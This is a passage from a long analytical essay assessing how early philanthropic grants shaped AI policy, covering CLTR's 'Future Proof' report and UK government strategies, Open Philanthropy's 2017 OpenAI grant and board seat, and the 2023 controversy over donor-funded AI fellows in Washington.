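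CLTR's methods suited that background. The EA Forum lists expert advice, criticism of policy decisions before officials commit to them, workshops, published recommendations and help placing experts in government. Private advice is useful to officials because they can ask basic questions without embarrassment. But it is very hard to evaluate, because officials don't cite it when they act on it and advisers who talk about it may not be invited back. The published recommendations are easier to trace.

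Tallinn's three grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund came to $2.8 million by June 2022. The $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund was the third-largest of the 26 grants in its round, according to EA Funds. CLTR also received $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation, according to the EA Forum's summary of its annual report for 2022. The private foundation that gave more than £1 million mainly makes social investments and supports poorer countries. It was not one of the small group of funders concerned with AI risk, so its gift is a more independent endorsement than the others. Together, these grants came to at least $4.2 million, or roughly £3.4 million.

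Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, was late to support CLTR. Its £4 million award of August 2024, even without the matching offer, was more than CLTR's known funding up to the end of 2022. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024) made the award public that October. By then Open Philanthropy had several years of CLTR's work to judge, whereas Tallinn and the smaller donors had taken the risk of funding it early.

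### What *Future Proof* asked for

CLTR's best-known publication, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), came out in June 2021, while Britain was still recovering from the pandemic. It set out what the government should do within a year about extreme risks, meaning threats with global reach that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. The report argued that COVID had made the public willing to pay for preparation but that this willingness would fade, as immunity does. It concentrated on AI and biological threats because climate change and nuclear weapons already received more attention.

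The recommendations with a price came to about £53 million a year, plus a £3 million prize. Most of that was £35 million for computing power, which the government would give free of charge to research on AI safety and to other socially useful projects. The remaining AI proposals were very cheap:

- £600,000 a year to track progress in AI and anticipate its effects
- £1.5 million a year for a fellowship like TechCongress, to place technical experts in Parliament and the civil service
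- £200,000 a year to test the safety and security of AI systems throughout their working lives

Ord and colleagues also wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. They wanted it to change its definition of an autonomous weapon too, which was so strict that no system under development anywhere would have met it.

For most of these goals, there was less doubt than with the chip controls about whether they would do more good than harm. If paying a few officials to follow AI research turned out to be a mistake, the government would lose £600,000 a year. Free computing power was riskier because researchers can use it to make AI more capable as well as safer.

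The AI section of *Future Proof* was written by Jess Whittlestone, then at CSER, Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, and GovAI's Anderljung. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord also worked, wrote the biosecurity section. Open Philanthropy had given that institute more than $14 million, so it had indirectly supported some of the expertise in *Future Proof* three years before it first paid CLTR. CLTR looks very cheap partly because other institutions were paying the people who wrote its report.

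### From the recommendations to government texts

CLTR published *Future Proof* at a good time, but the timing makes its influence harder to establish. The government had published the Integrated Review, its plan for security, defence and foreign policy, in March 2021. It had also already promised an AI strategy and a resilience strategy, announced a review of its biosecurity strategy, and was having outsiders examine the National Security Risk Assessment, its internal ranking of threats to the country. All of these would have gone ahead without *Future Proof*, so CLTR can claim credit only for influencing their content.

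| *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Later government text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Build capacity to anticipate AI progress and its risks | National AI Strategy, September 2021: the Office for AI is to consider long-term risks | Partial |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command systems | Defence AI strategy, June 2022: humans keep political control of nuclear weapons | Weaker |
| Capture future and low-probability risks in the national assessment | From 2022: accidents and natural hazards assessed over five years instead of two | Partial |
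| Appoint a chief risk officer who can hold ministers to account | Resilience Framework, December 2022: a head of resilience who guides good practice | Weaker |
| Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council | Biological Security Strategy, June 2023: a council of that name | Close |
| Offer a £3 million prize for software that finds unknown pathogens in patients' samples | Biological Security Strategy: the same technology in a national surveillance network | Same aim, different means |
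| Screen all orders for synthetic DNA | Biological Security Strategy: no firm commitment to regulate | Not adopted |

(These are the recommendations with the clearest counterparts, not a random sample, so they don't give a success rate.)

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published three months after *Future Proof*, has a section on the longer term. Ministers acknowledged in the strategy that AI as capable as people but not aligned with human values would be a serious risk, and they asked the Office for AI to look into it. This was unusual for a government in 2021, and some effective altruists credit CLTR with it.

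Crediting CLTR with the strategy's passage on long-term risk is plausible but unproven. The University of Birmingham (2021) traces the strategy as a whole to a 2017 report on the AI industry and a roadmap by the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers. Neither explains the passage on long-term risk, and few organisations in London were pressing that subject. But officials may have got the idea from Ord, who had already advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office, and the passage committed them to very little.

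CLTR's influence is easiest to believe in the case of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). Soon after it came out, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues disclosed in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and had been advising the ministry on how to manage AI's risks. They listed commitments that reflected their recommendations, including one to keep a broad view of possible threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise".

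Soldiers normally call a threat existential if it could destroy their country. Putting the word next to "extreme risks" is much more typical of *Future Proof*, whose writers had also seen drafts, so they are the most likely source of the phrase. An earlier draft without the phrase would nearly prove this. Even so, CLTR would have to share the credit, because five of the seven people who wrote the response worked at CSER and another at GovAI.

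Official acknowledgement for the ethical principles for military AI went to a government unit, not CLTR. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes how the unit developed the principles with the ministry. The accounts of CLTR's role come from CLTR and its co-authors.

Whittlestone and colleagues also acknowledged that they still wanted a panel of experts on extreme risks, more staff trained in AI safety, and some indication of when the ministry would decide that AI was too dangerous to use. They worried that the ministry was eager to deploy AI "at pace" before it had adequate ways to test it. The ministry had accepted that AI might pose existential risks but had not said who would watch for them.

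The ministry promised human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI, which leaves room for AI in the systems that detect an attack or pass on orders. The American commission on AI had recommended in March 2021 that only humans should authorise a nuclear strike, and the ministry's promise is closer to that than to CLTR's proposal. The definition of autonomous weapons was still unsettled in December 2023, when a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable one.

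Ord and colleagues had complained that the national risk assessment tended to leave out future risks and unlikely ones. The government later extended the assessment's horizon from two years to five for accidents and natural hazards, but kept it at two for deliberate attacks. Five years is still short for the dangers CLTR cared about. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe covered a century. The Royal Academy of Engineering had also reviewed the assessment's methods at the Cabinet Office's request, and a House of Lords committee had held an inquiry into risk planning, so officials were hearing similar criticism from bodies with more standing than CLTR.

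The closest match in wording to *Future Proof* is the Biosecurity Leadership Council in the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*. But Ord and colleagues had modelled their council on an existing one for synthetic biology, and officials could have taken the name from there too. Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, trace the proposal for a council to evidence for a parliamentary inquiry in 2019. They connect *Future Proof* instead with the idea of an outside advisory board to check the government's work.

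CLTR had answered the government's call for evidence and then joined discussions with the officials writing the strategy. The call drew 61 submissions on behalf of 118 people and organisations, according to the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy summary of public response* (2022). The invitation to the discussions is better evidence of CLTR's influence than its submission, because officials choose whom to invite.

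Rose and colleagues could not tell whether the £1.5 billion a year that accompanied the strategy was new money. If it was mostly existing spending, an evaluator who credited CLTR with a share of it would be badly wrong. They were also still asking ministers to commit to regulating DNA synthesis. This matters more than most of the other proposals because a terrorist could order the genetic material for a dangerous virus. CLTR had more success with proposals for councils and advisory boards than with proposals for rules that would impose costs on companies.

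### Where the taskforce came from

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A month later it gave the taskforce £100 million. At first ministers mainly wanted to build British expertise in these models and use them in public services, with safety as a secondary aim. They took the successful COVID vaccine taskforce as their example.

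In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made Ian Hogarth chair of the government's AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that spring for slowing down the race to build "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, had helped to set up the taskforce and went on to organise the international AI safety summit that Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November. By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

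Nobody has an undisputed claim to have proposed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called for the taskforce to report directly to Sunak and for the AI Council to be dissolved. But the taskforce already existed when the paper was published, so this advice can only have affected its powers.

The case for CLTR's influence begins with two proposals in its 2021 report *Future Proof*, one to track progress in AI and one to stress-test AI systems. Together they describe something very close to the taskforce, a government body that measures what AI systems can do and looks for their flaws. The proposals would have cost £800,000 a year, while the taskforce began with £100 million. CLTR may have helped to supply the idea, but ChatGPT is a much better explanation for the money.

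The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) also responded to the government's plans for regulating AI in September 2022, and had sent evidence to a House of Commons inquiry by 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out. Anyone can make such submissions, but these at least show that CLTR was working on AI policy before the subject drew wide attention.

The most concrete link is Leung, who sat on CLTR's board in 2021 and later became the institute's chief technology officer. But she was one of several GovAI alumni who joined, and Hogarth would have had good reason to hire her even if CLTR had never existed.

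But Sunak's own aims and the powerful people with access to him explain why he took up AI safety as prime minister in the summer of 2023 much better than a report from 2021 does. In May 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and within a week all three had signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. Clifford and Hogarth could speak to him or his advisers directly. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology after leaving the European Union, and a summit on AI was a way to do it.

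The groundwork may better explain why Britain could act so fast once Sunak had decided. ChatGPT reached other countries at the same time, but Japan did not open a similar institute until February 2024, and Canada did not until November 2024. Britain already had officials who had written about long-term AI risk and researchers who were used to working with them. It also had DeepMind's headquarters, technically skilled intelligence agencies and two universities that had studied these risks for years, so the comparison doesn't show how much CLTR added.

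If CLTR raised the chance that the taskforce would concentrate on safety by four percentage points, its share of the first £100 million would be £4 million, slightly more than all its known funding up to 2022. That would be enough on its own to justify the early grants, provided the government's safety work did as much good per pound as the donors' other options. But the evidence fits an increase of one percentage point equally well, and CLTR's share would then be £1 million, which would not be enough on its own.

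CLTR did not think the taskforce was enough. In the summer of 2023, it published a guide for policymakers with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023) reports the guide's conclusion that Britain was still not resilient enough to the risks of AI, from those that arise when developers design and train systems to those that come from years of use.

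### Influence per pound

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy alone gave CSET about 24 times CLTR's total known funding. CSET would therefore have had to achieve 24 times as much to be equally good value. It has produced far more published research, data and translations than CLTR, but it probably hasn't had 24 times as much influence on the US government as CLTR has had on the British government.

One reason is that power in Britain is more concentrated. A prime minister with a majority usually controls Parliament, and a few teams in the Cabinet Office and the main departments write most national strategies. An adviser who knows a dozen of the right officials can reach nearly everyone who matters. In Washington the same adviser would face two chambers of Congress, their committees, the White House and several large agencies, any of which might block a proposal, and would compete with many more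 think tanks for attention. A small British group with good contacts can do things that would require a large staff in Washington.

The same concentration of power makes influence easier to lose in Britain than in the United States, where laws are harder to pass and to repeal. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, and each could bring in new advisers and drop the previous one's plans.

Influence in London is also worth less if the aim is to make transformative AI safer. Britain lacks the control over the chip supply chain that made the American export controls possible, and most of the leading AI companies are American. It can test their models, call summits and set an example, but it can't do much if a company in California refuses to cooperate. A funder comparing the two think tanks therefore has to discount CLTR's larger effect per pound because what it affected mattered less. But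 a British strategy on pandemics or military ethics is much less likely to do serious harm than a trade restriction that antagonises China.

Labour's victory in the July 2024 election again tested CLTR's access to government. Two funders evidently thought the new government would still listen to its advice. Open Philanthropy made its large grant in August, and Longview Philanthropy lists another $150,000 that year for CLTR's advice on biosecurity and AI.

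The new government kept the biosecurity strategy. The *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*, a UK Government document that runs to July 2026, sets targets for the coming year and gives particular attention to AI-assisted biological threats, where CLTR's two main subjects overlap. But officials can keep carrying out a strategy without consulting the people who advised on it, so the report is better evidence that the policy lasted than that CLTR kept its access. Leung's appointment as the prime minister's AI adviser is a clearer sign that somebody from CLTR's early circle was still listened to under Labour, although by then she was working inside the government.

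## The 2017 OpenAI grant and less-cited grants

CSET, GovAI and CLTR, which people tend to mention when arguing that early money for AI policy worked, are a biased sample of the early grants because they are the ones that became well known. Muehlhauser's 2020 account for Open Philanthropy allows a fairer test. One of its footnotes lists all 37 grants the organisation had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and he compiled it before anyone could know how most of them would turn out. Seventeen of the grants dated from 2020.

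| Muehlhauser's guess at the share that supported AI governance | Number of grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 22 | CSET, the Wilson Center, the World Economic Forum, WestExec |
| 35% to 90% | 4 | OpenAI, AI Impacts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| Less than 35% | 11 | The Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours |

The list covers one funder and stops in 2020. It also includes the early grant that critics attack most, $30 million for OpenAI.

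### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

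Muehlhauser's guess implies that between $10.5 million and $27 million of the grant supported governance. That figure is strange for a laboratory that spent most of its effort on technical research, and makes sense only if Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for the board seat. The grant page supports this reading. Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant instead.

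Open Philanthropy expected the leading AI laboratories to determine how seriously the field took safety, and groups that only studied the risks to have much less influence. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates for a close relationship. It also thought OpenAI was likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that a funder already working with OpenAI could respond to unforeseen events. OpenAI had other sources of money, so it would not depend on Open Philanthropy as most grantees in the field did.

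The forecast that OpenAI would become important was very good for 2017. But a company's importance only gives a funder a reason to want influence over it, and the funder still has to gain and keep that influence.

Open Philanthropy also relied largely on its technical advisers, including the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates. Both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and had consulted other laboratories and safety organisations. Still, it should have wanted advice on its largest grant in the field from people with less reason to favour OpenAI.

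### From Karnofsky to Toner

After Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four directors, alongside Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman, according to OpenAI. He could therefore have influenced the 2019 decision to create a for-profit subsidiary controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit, which was probably the most important decision about OpenAI's structure during his time there. His part in it is not publicly known.

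Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. That September the board appointed CSET's Helen Toner, whom OpenAI (2021) describes as an expert on AI policy. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy but did not represent it on the board, and its three-year grant had already ended. A causal link between the grant and her appointment is therefore plausible but weak.

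On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that the remaining directors were Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. A majority of the six-member board was four, so if the board followed ordinary majority rule, it needed Toner's vote.

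Altman returned as chief executive four days after the decision, with the backing of most of OpenAI's employees and its main partner, Microsoft. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

Toner explained her reasons at length the following May, when she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). She testified similarly in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, telling the jury that the board had learned of ChatGPT from social media and not from the company (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the company was right.

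A law firm, WilmerHale, had investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but too quickly and without hearing Altman's side. It also found that the directors had acted because of a loss of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. This counts against the idea that the seat served as a check on dangerous AI, though perhaps less than it seems to, because directors can't oversee safety either if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them.

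### The restructuring

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. Under state law, her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

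*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the conditions she obtained. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

These powers are formally stronger than those a single director had, but the people who hold them overlap with the people they supervise. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all of the nonprofit's directors at the time of the restructuring, including Altman, were also to sit on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The nonprofit's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft owned about 27%.

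In September 2026 Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the American government on AI standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation says he will observe the company's board without a vote, which makes him the second separate director that Delaware had required within a year. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the 2017 grant, and he now helps supervise safety at OpenAI without any funder having paid for his seat.

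### Did the grant buy oversight?

In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to assess whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years.

The main public account of Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board comes from Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He was unsure what he could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. That is true of boards in general, but his account describes only what Karnofsky tried to do and doesn't identify a decision he changed.

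Supporters of the grant can also argue that if Karnofsky helped keep the nonprofit in control in 2019, he preserved something for the attorneys general to defend six years later, which could be worth far more than $30 million. They can point to the reforms that followed the 2023 crisis, when OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and its decision to do so might have held if the directors had prepared better.

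The evidence that the grant achieved little is easier to check. ChatGPT did more than any other product to start the commercial race in AI, and the directors responsible for the nonprofit's mission apparently heard about it when the public did. A year later they used their strongest power and fired Sam Altman, the CEO, but he was reinstated within days because the employees and Microsoft could take the business elsewhere. Toner and McCauley then lost their board seats, which ended whatever influence the grant still had. The protections that exist now came from two state governments with the legal power to object.

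The sceptics have the better case about 2021 to 2023, but the question is still open for Karnofsky's own term. Minutes or testimony about the 2019 decision would do more to settle it than further argument about 2023.

### Did it speed up the race?

If the grant bought little oversight and had no other effects, the only loss was the money. The more serious charge is that it helped OpenAI build powerful AI sooner, either by funding the company or by making it respectable among people who worried about AI.

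OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, so $10 million was about a third of its budget that year and a smaller share as the company grew. The grant's effect on the pace of research depends on who would have paid instead. Moskovitz thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of money, and created its for-profit arm, somewhat earlier than 2019. He also thinks the original donors might have given more, and he sees practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start. If he is right, Open Philanthropy's money mostly replaced other people's and may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for longer. He is not a neutral judge of his own gift, but he knew the company's finances at the time and, as a director of another AI laboratory, had watched it raise money.

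The objection about respectability dates from the year of the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so the grant's value to OpenAI must have been Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was about seven times the total that CLTR is known to have received by the end of 2022.

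An endorsement could have encouraged people who worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, where many of them made its systems more capable. In a later online debate, one defender of the grant guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, but thought most of them would have worked there anyway. If the grant was responsible for 2% of that effect, the world lost four days to three weeks of preparation; if it was responsible for 20%, the world lost five weeks to seven months, which would be a very large loss compared with what the board seat is known to have achieved. Nobody has good evidence for either percentage.

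In January 2023, ten months before the crisis, Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also argued that critics should judge the grant separately from the company, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. That is fair, but his defence then depends on those decisions, about which the public knows very little.

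A funder weighing a similar offer should at least compare it with what OpenAI first asked for. A grant restricted to safety research would not have come with a board seat, but it would have produced research that others could read and been a weaker endorsement of the company as a whole.

### The smaller grants

Most of the other entries on the 2020 list are little known. Muehlhauser's footnote doesn't give amounts, which are on each grant's own page. The main text, as it now appears on Open Philanthropy's new website, describes work he had found helpful. He did not limit these examples to work his employer had funded, so an evaluator has to check whether a grant could have paid for each one.

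| Grants | Work that Muehlhauser mentions | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center, 2018 and two in 2020 | AI seminars for congressional and executive staff and some members of Congress | Officials attended, but no decision is linked to the seminars |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), for Danzig, 2017 and 2018 | *Technology Roulette* | The report shaped Open Philanthropy's case for CSET |
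| CNAS, for Scharre, two in 2020 | A 2019 essay on competition in AI | None, since the essay came before the grants |
| WestExec, 2020 | A report on testing AI systems, by Flournoy and others | No decision linked to it |
| World Economic Forum, 2020 | None | None offered |

The Wilson Center received $496,540 for its seminars in June 2020 alone. The seminars reached the right audience, which many think-tank reports fail to do. A funder could also find out whether they did any good, by having the Center ask former participants what they had worked on since and compare them with colleagues who had applied but missed out because the seminars were full.

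Danzig's report has the clearest influence of any work in the table, but it influenced the organisation that paid to publicise it. To count as having affected policy, the report would need to have changed the mind of someone in the Pentagon or Congress.

Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, co-founded the consulting firm WestExec. Her report was about assurance in AI systems, one of the few goals that Open Philanthropy already thought beneficial. One of her co-authors, Avril Haines, became director of national intelligence in January 2021. An evaluator could reasonably start by asking whether the intelligence agencies changed how they tested AI after that, but the grant played no part in her appointment.

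Scharre unsuccessfully opposed the chip export controls, a failure that a list of successes would omit. The grants were not made for that purpose, so it does not count against them.

A grant can just as easily be credited with work that came before it. The 2020 list includes a grant to George Mason University for Hanson, whose book on emulated minds Muehlhauser had found very informative. The grant and the book both date from 2016, and a book like that takes years to write, so the grant is unlikely to have paid for it.

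### How the 37 grants come out

Five of the 37 grants have a traceable effect: CSET's, OpenAI's, and the three that supported Dafoe's research group and GovAI. This count is generous because it credits each grant with what the grantee went on to do and includes effects that may have been harmful. People still disagree about whether two of those effects, the chip controls and the dismissal of Altman, did any good.

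No grant on the list has been shown to have had no effect, but the other 32 cannot be judged yet. For 11 of them, Muehlhauser's account at least identifies something the grantee made or did: three for the Wilson Center's seminars, two for Danzig, two for the engineer Andrew Lohn's work on assurance, one for WestExec, and three for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It identifies no product that can be tied to the remaining 21.

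The five grants with traceable effects totaled about $86 million, nearly all of it for CSET and OpenAI. Four of the other grants, two to the Future of Humanity Institute and one each to UCLA and the Wilson Center, totaled another $16 million.

The effects of large grants are also easier to trace, because the recipients publish annual reports and attract journalists. Suppose an evaluator gives any grant a 30% chance of having changed a decision, then finds no sign that it did. If 80% of real effects would leave a public trace, as might be true of an institute the size of CSET, the chance falls to about 8%. For a seminar, where perhaps one real effect in 20 would leave a trace, it falls only to 29%. The lack of reported effects from the Wilson Center's seminars is therefore almost no evidence that they failed, though it isn't evidence that they worked either. The people who could say are the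 congressional staff who attended in 2018, and they have mostly changed jobs.

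## When the funding becomes the controversy

From October 2023, critics treated the early grants themselves as evidence that a few rich donors had captured American AI policy. No grantee wanted this backlash, which journalists traced in detail. A funder can estimate the harm from such a backlash before making a grant.

Suppose a funder expects a $1 million grant to do 30 units of good, which is above the minimum of 25 used earlier. If the grant also has a 30% chance of provoking a backlash that does 20 units of damage, its expected value falls by 6 units to 24, and the funder should refuse it. But if three-quarters of that damage would have happened anyway, the grant adds only 1.5 units of expected damage and is still worth making.

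Much of the damage from a controversial grant falls on other people, so a funder that considers only its own reputation will underestimate it. Berger learned this from Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that Open Philanthropy had helped to buy. He saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, so he did not object to the grant. Critics mocked the building as a castle for effective altruists, and the mockery hurt many organisations that had nothing to do with the purchase.

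The AI policy grants were easy to attack because one donor funded several linked organisations, people from those organisations took jobs in government, and the donor had ties to companies that the government might regulate. A journalist could therefore connect an investor in an AI company to a Senate office through a series of intermediaries. Each of those connections can be real even if the investor has no influence on the office.

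### What Politico documented

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, most visibly through Horizon. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

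Bordelon also documented the ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company in 2021, Muehlhauser was one of its four directors, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring, to spend as Matheny saw fit. In September, Matheny joined a five-member trust connected with Anthropic.

The most awkward document was an email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was unfinished.

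Bordelon's larger conclusions relied on the opinions of critics. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licences would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who had helped write the White House's proposed AI bill of rights, made similar objections. But Bordelon identified no provision that a fellow had written to please a donor, and some placements fitted the story badly. Senator Todd Young's fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act.

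Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows and that money did not motivate its donors or grantees. Zwetsloot denied screening applicants for their beliefs about AI risk, although a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said that the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, and that it valued ideological diversity. The senators' offices that commented said that senators made their own decisions. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.

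### How the criticism spread

The progressive broadcaster TYT (2023) covered the story the same day. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", which went further than what Bordelon had established. Commentators then interpreted the facts to suit their own politics. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) described a scheme to make policy that favoured Silicon Valley, while the Daily Caller News Foundation, on the right, called the same network "left-wing".

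Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the issue in July 2024, when he wrote to four federal agencies to ask about AI staff paid by outside organisations. One of the letters (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites Bordelon in a footnote. Cruz claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration's AI policy "from the inside". In November, according to FedScoop, he asked the Justice Department whether GovAI, a British organisation, had registered as a foreign agent.

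David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broadest accusation. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn and a few others. As evidence that the spending had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's grants, so the poll is weak evidence that the grants changed public opinion.

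In March 2026 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended (reproduced in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). This is true of at least one former CSET fellow, Chhabra. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September the Defense Department was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A month later the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down.

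### The funder's answers

In March 2024 Berger replied to the charge of undue influence. He welcomed hard questions, wanted more funders to join, and stressed how much his grantees disagreed with one another. For example, researchers he had funded found that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens, while RAND reported that the models of the time did not make a biological attack more likely. But both groups were studying a catastrophic risk, so their disagreement doesn't address the concerns of critics who want Congress to spend its time on privacy.

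A year later Berger was more worried. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), he described a well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation and admitted, "I didn't predict this degree of countermobilization". He thought some opposition was easy to explain, since AI had become very valuable and had not yet caused a large public disaster. He also wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, for instance with the original version of a California bill, which had mobilised some thoughtful opponents.

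Open Philanthropy published four reservations about CSET in 2019, and none of them concerned a political attack on Open Philanthropy or its grantees. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was hiring a director of government relations. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Berger and Oehlsen made it a principle to keep the work bipartisan.

### Which charges hold up

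The charge of secrecy is partly right. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and Horizon named the fellows and their hosts on its website, which helped Bordelon write the story. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from. Muehlhauser, posting online as lukeprog, later wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from people working "mostly behind-the-scenes", and gave the chip export controls as an arguable example. He may be right, but quiet work looks much worse if a reporter uncovers it before the people doing it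 have explained it.

The evidence is strongest for a conflict of interest, if the term describes people's circumstances rather than their conduct. Open Philanthropy was paying for advice on AI policy while its main donor owned part of an AI company and one of its staff sat on that company's board. The conflict existed even if everybody behaved honestly, and nobody has produced evidence that they didn't. The companies wanted different policies. Altman had asked Congress to require licences, whereas Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them. Levine argued that strict rules would burden the richest companies most, but many experts disputed this.

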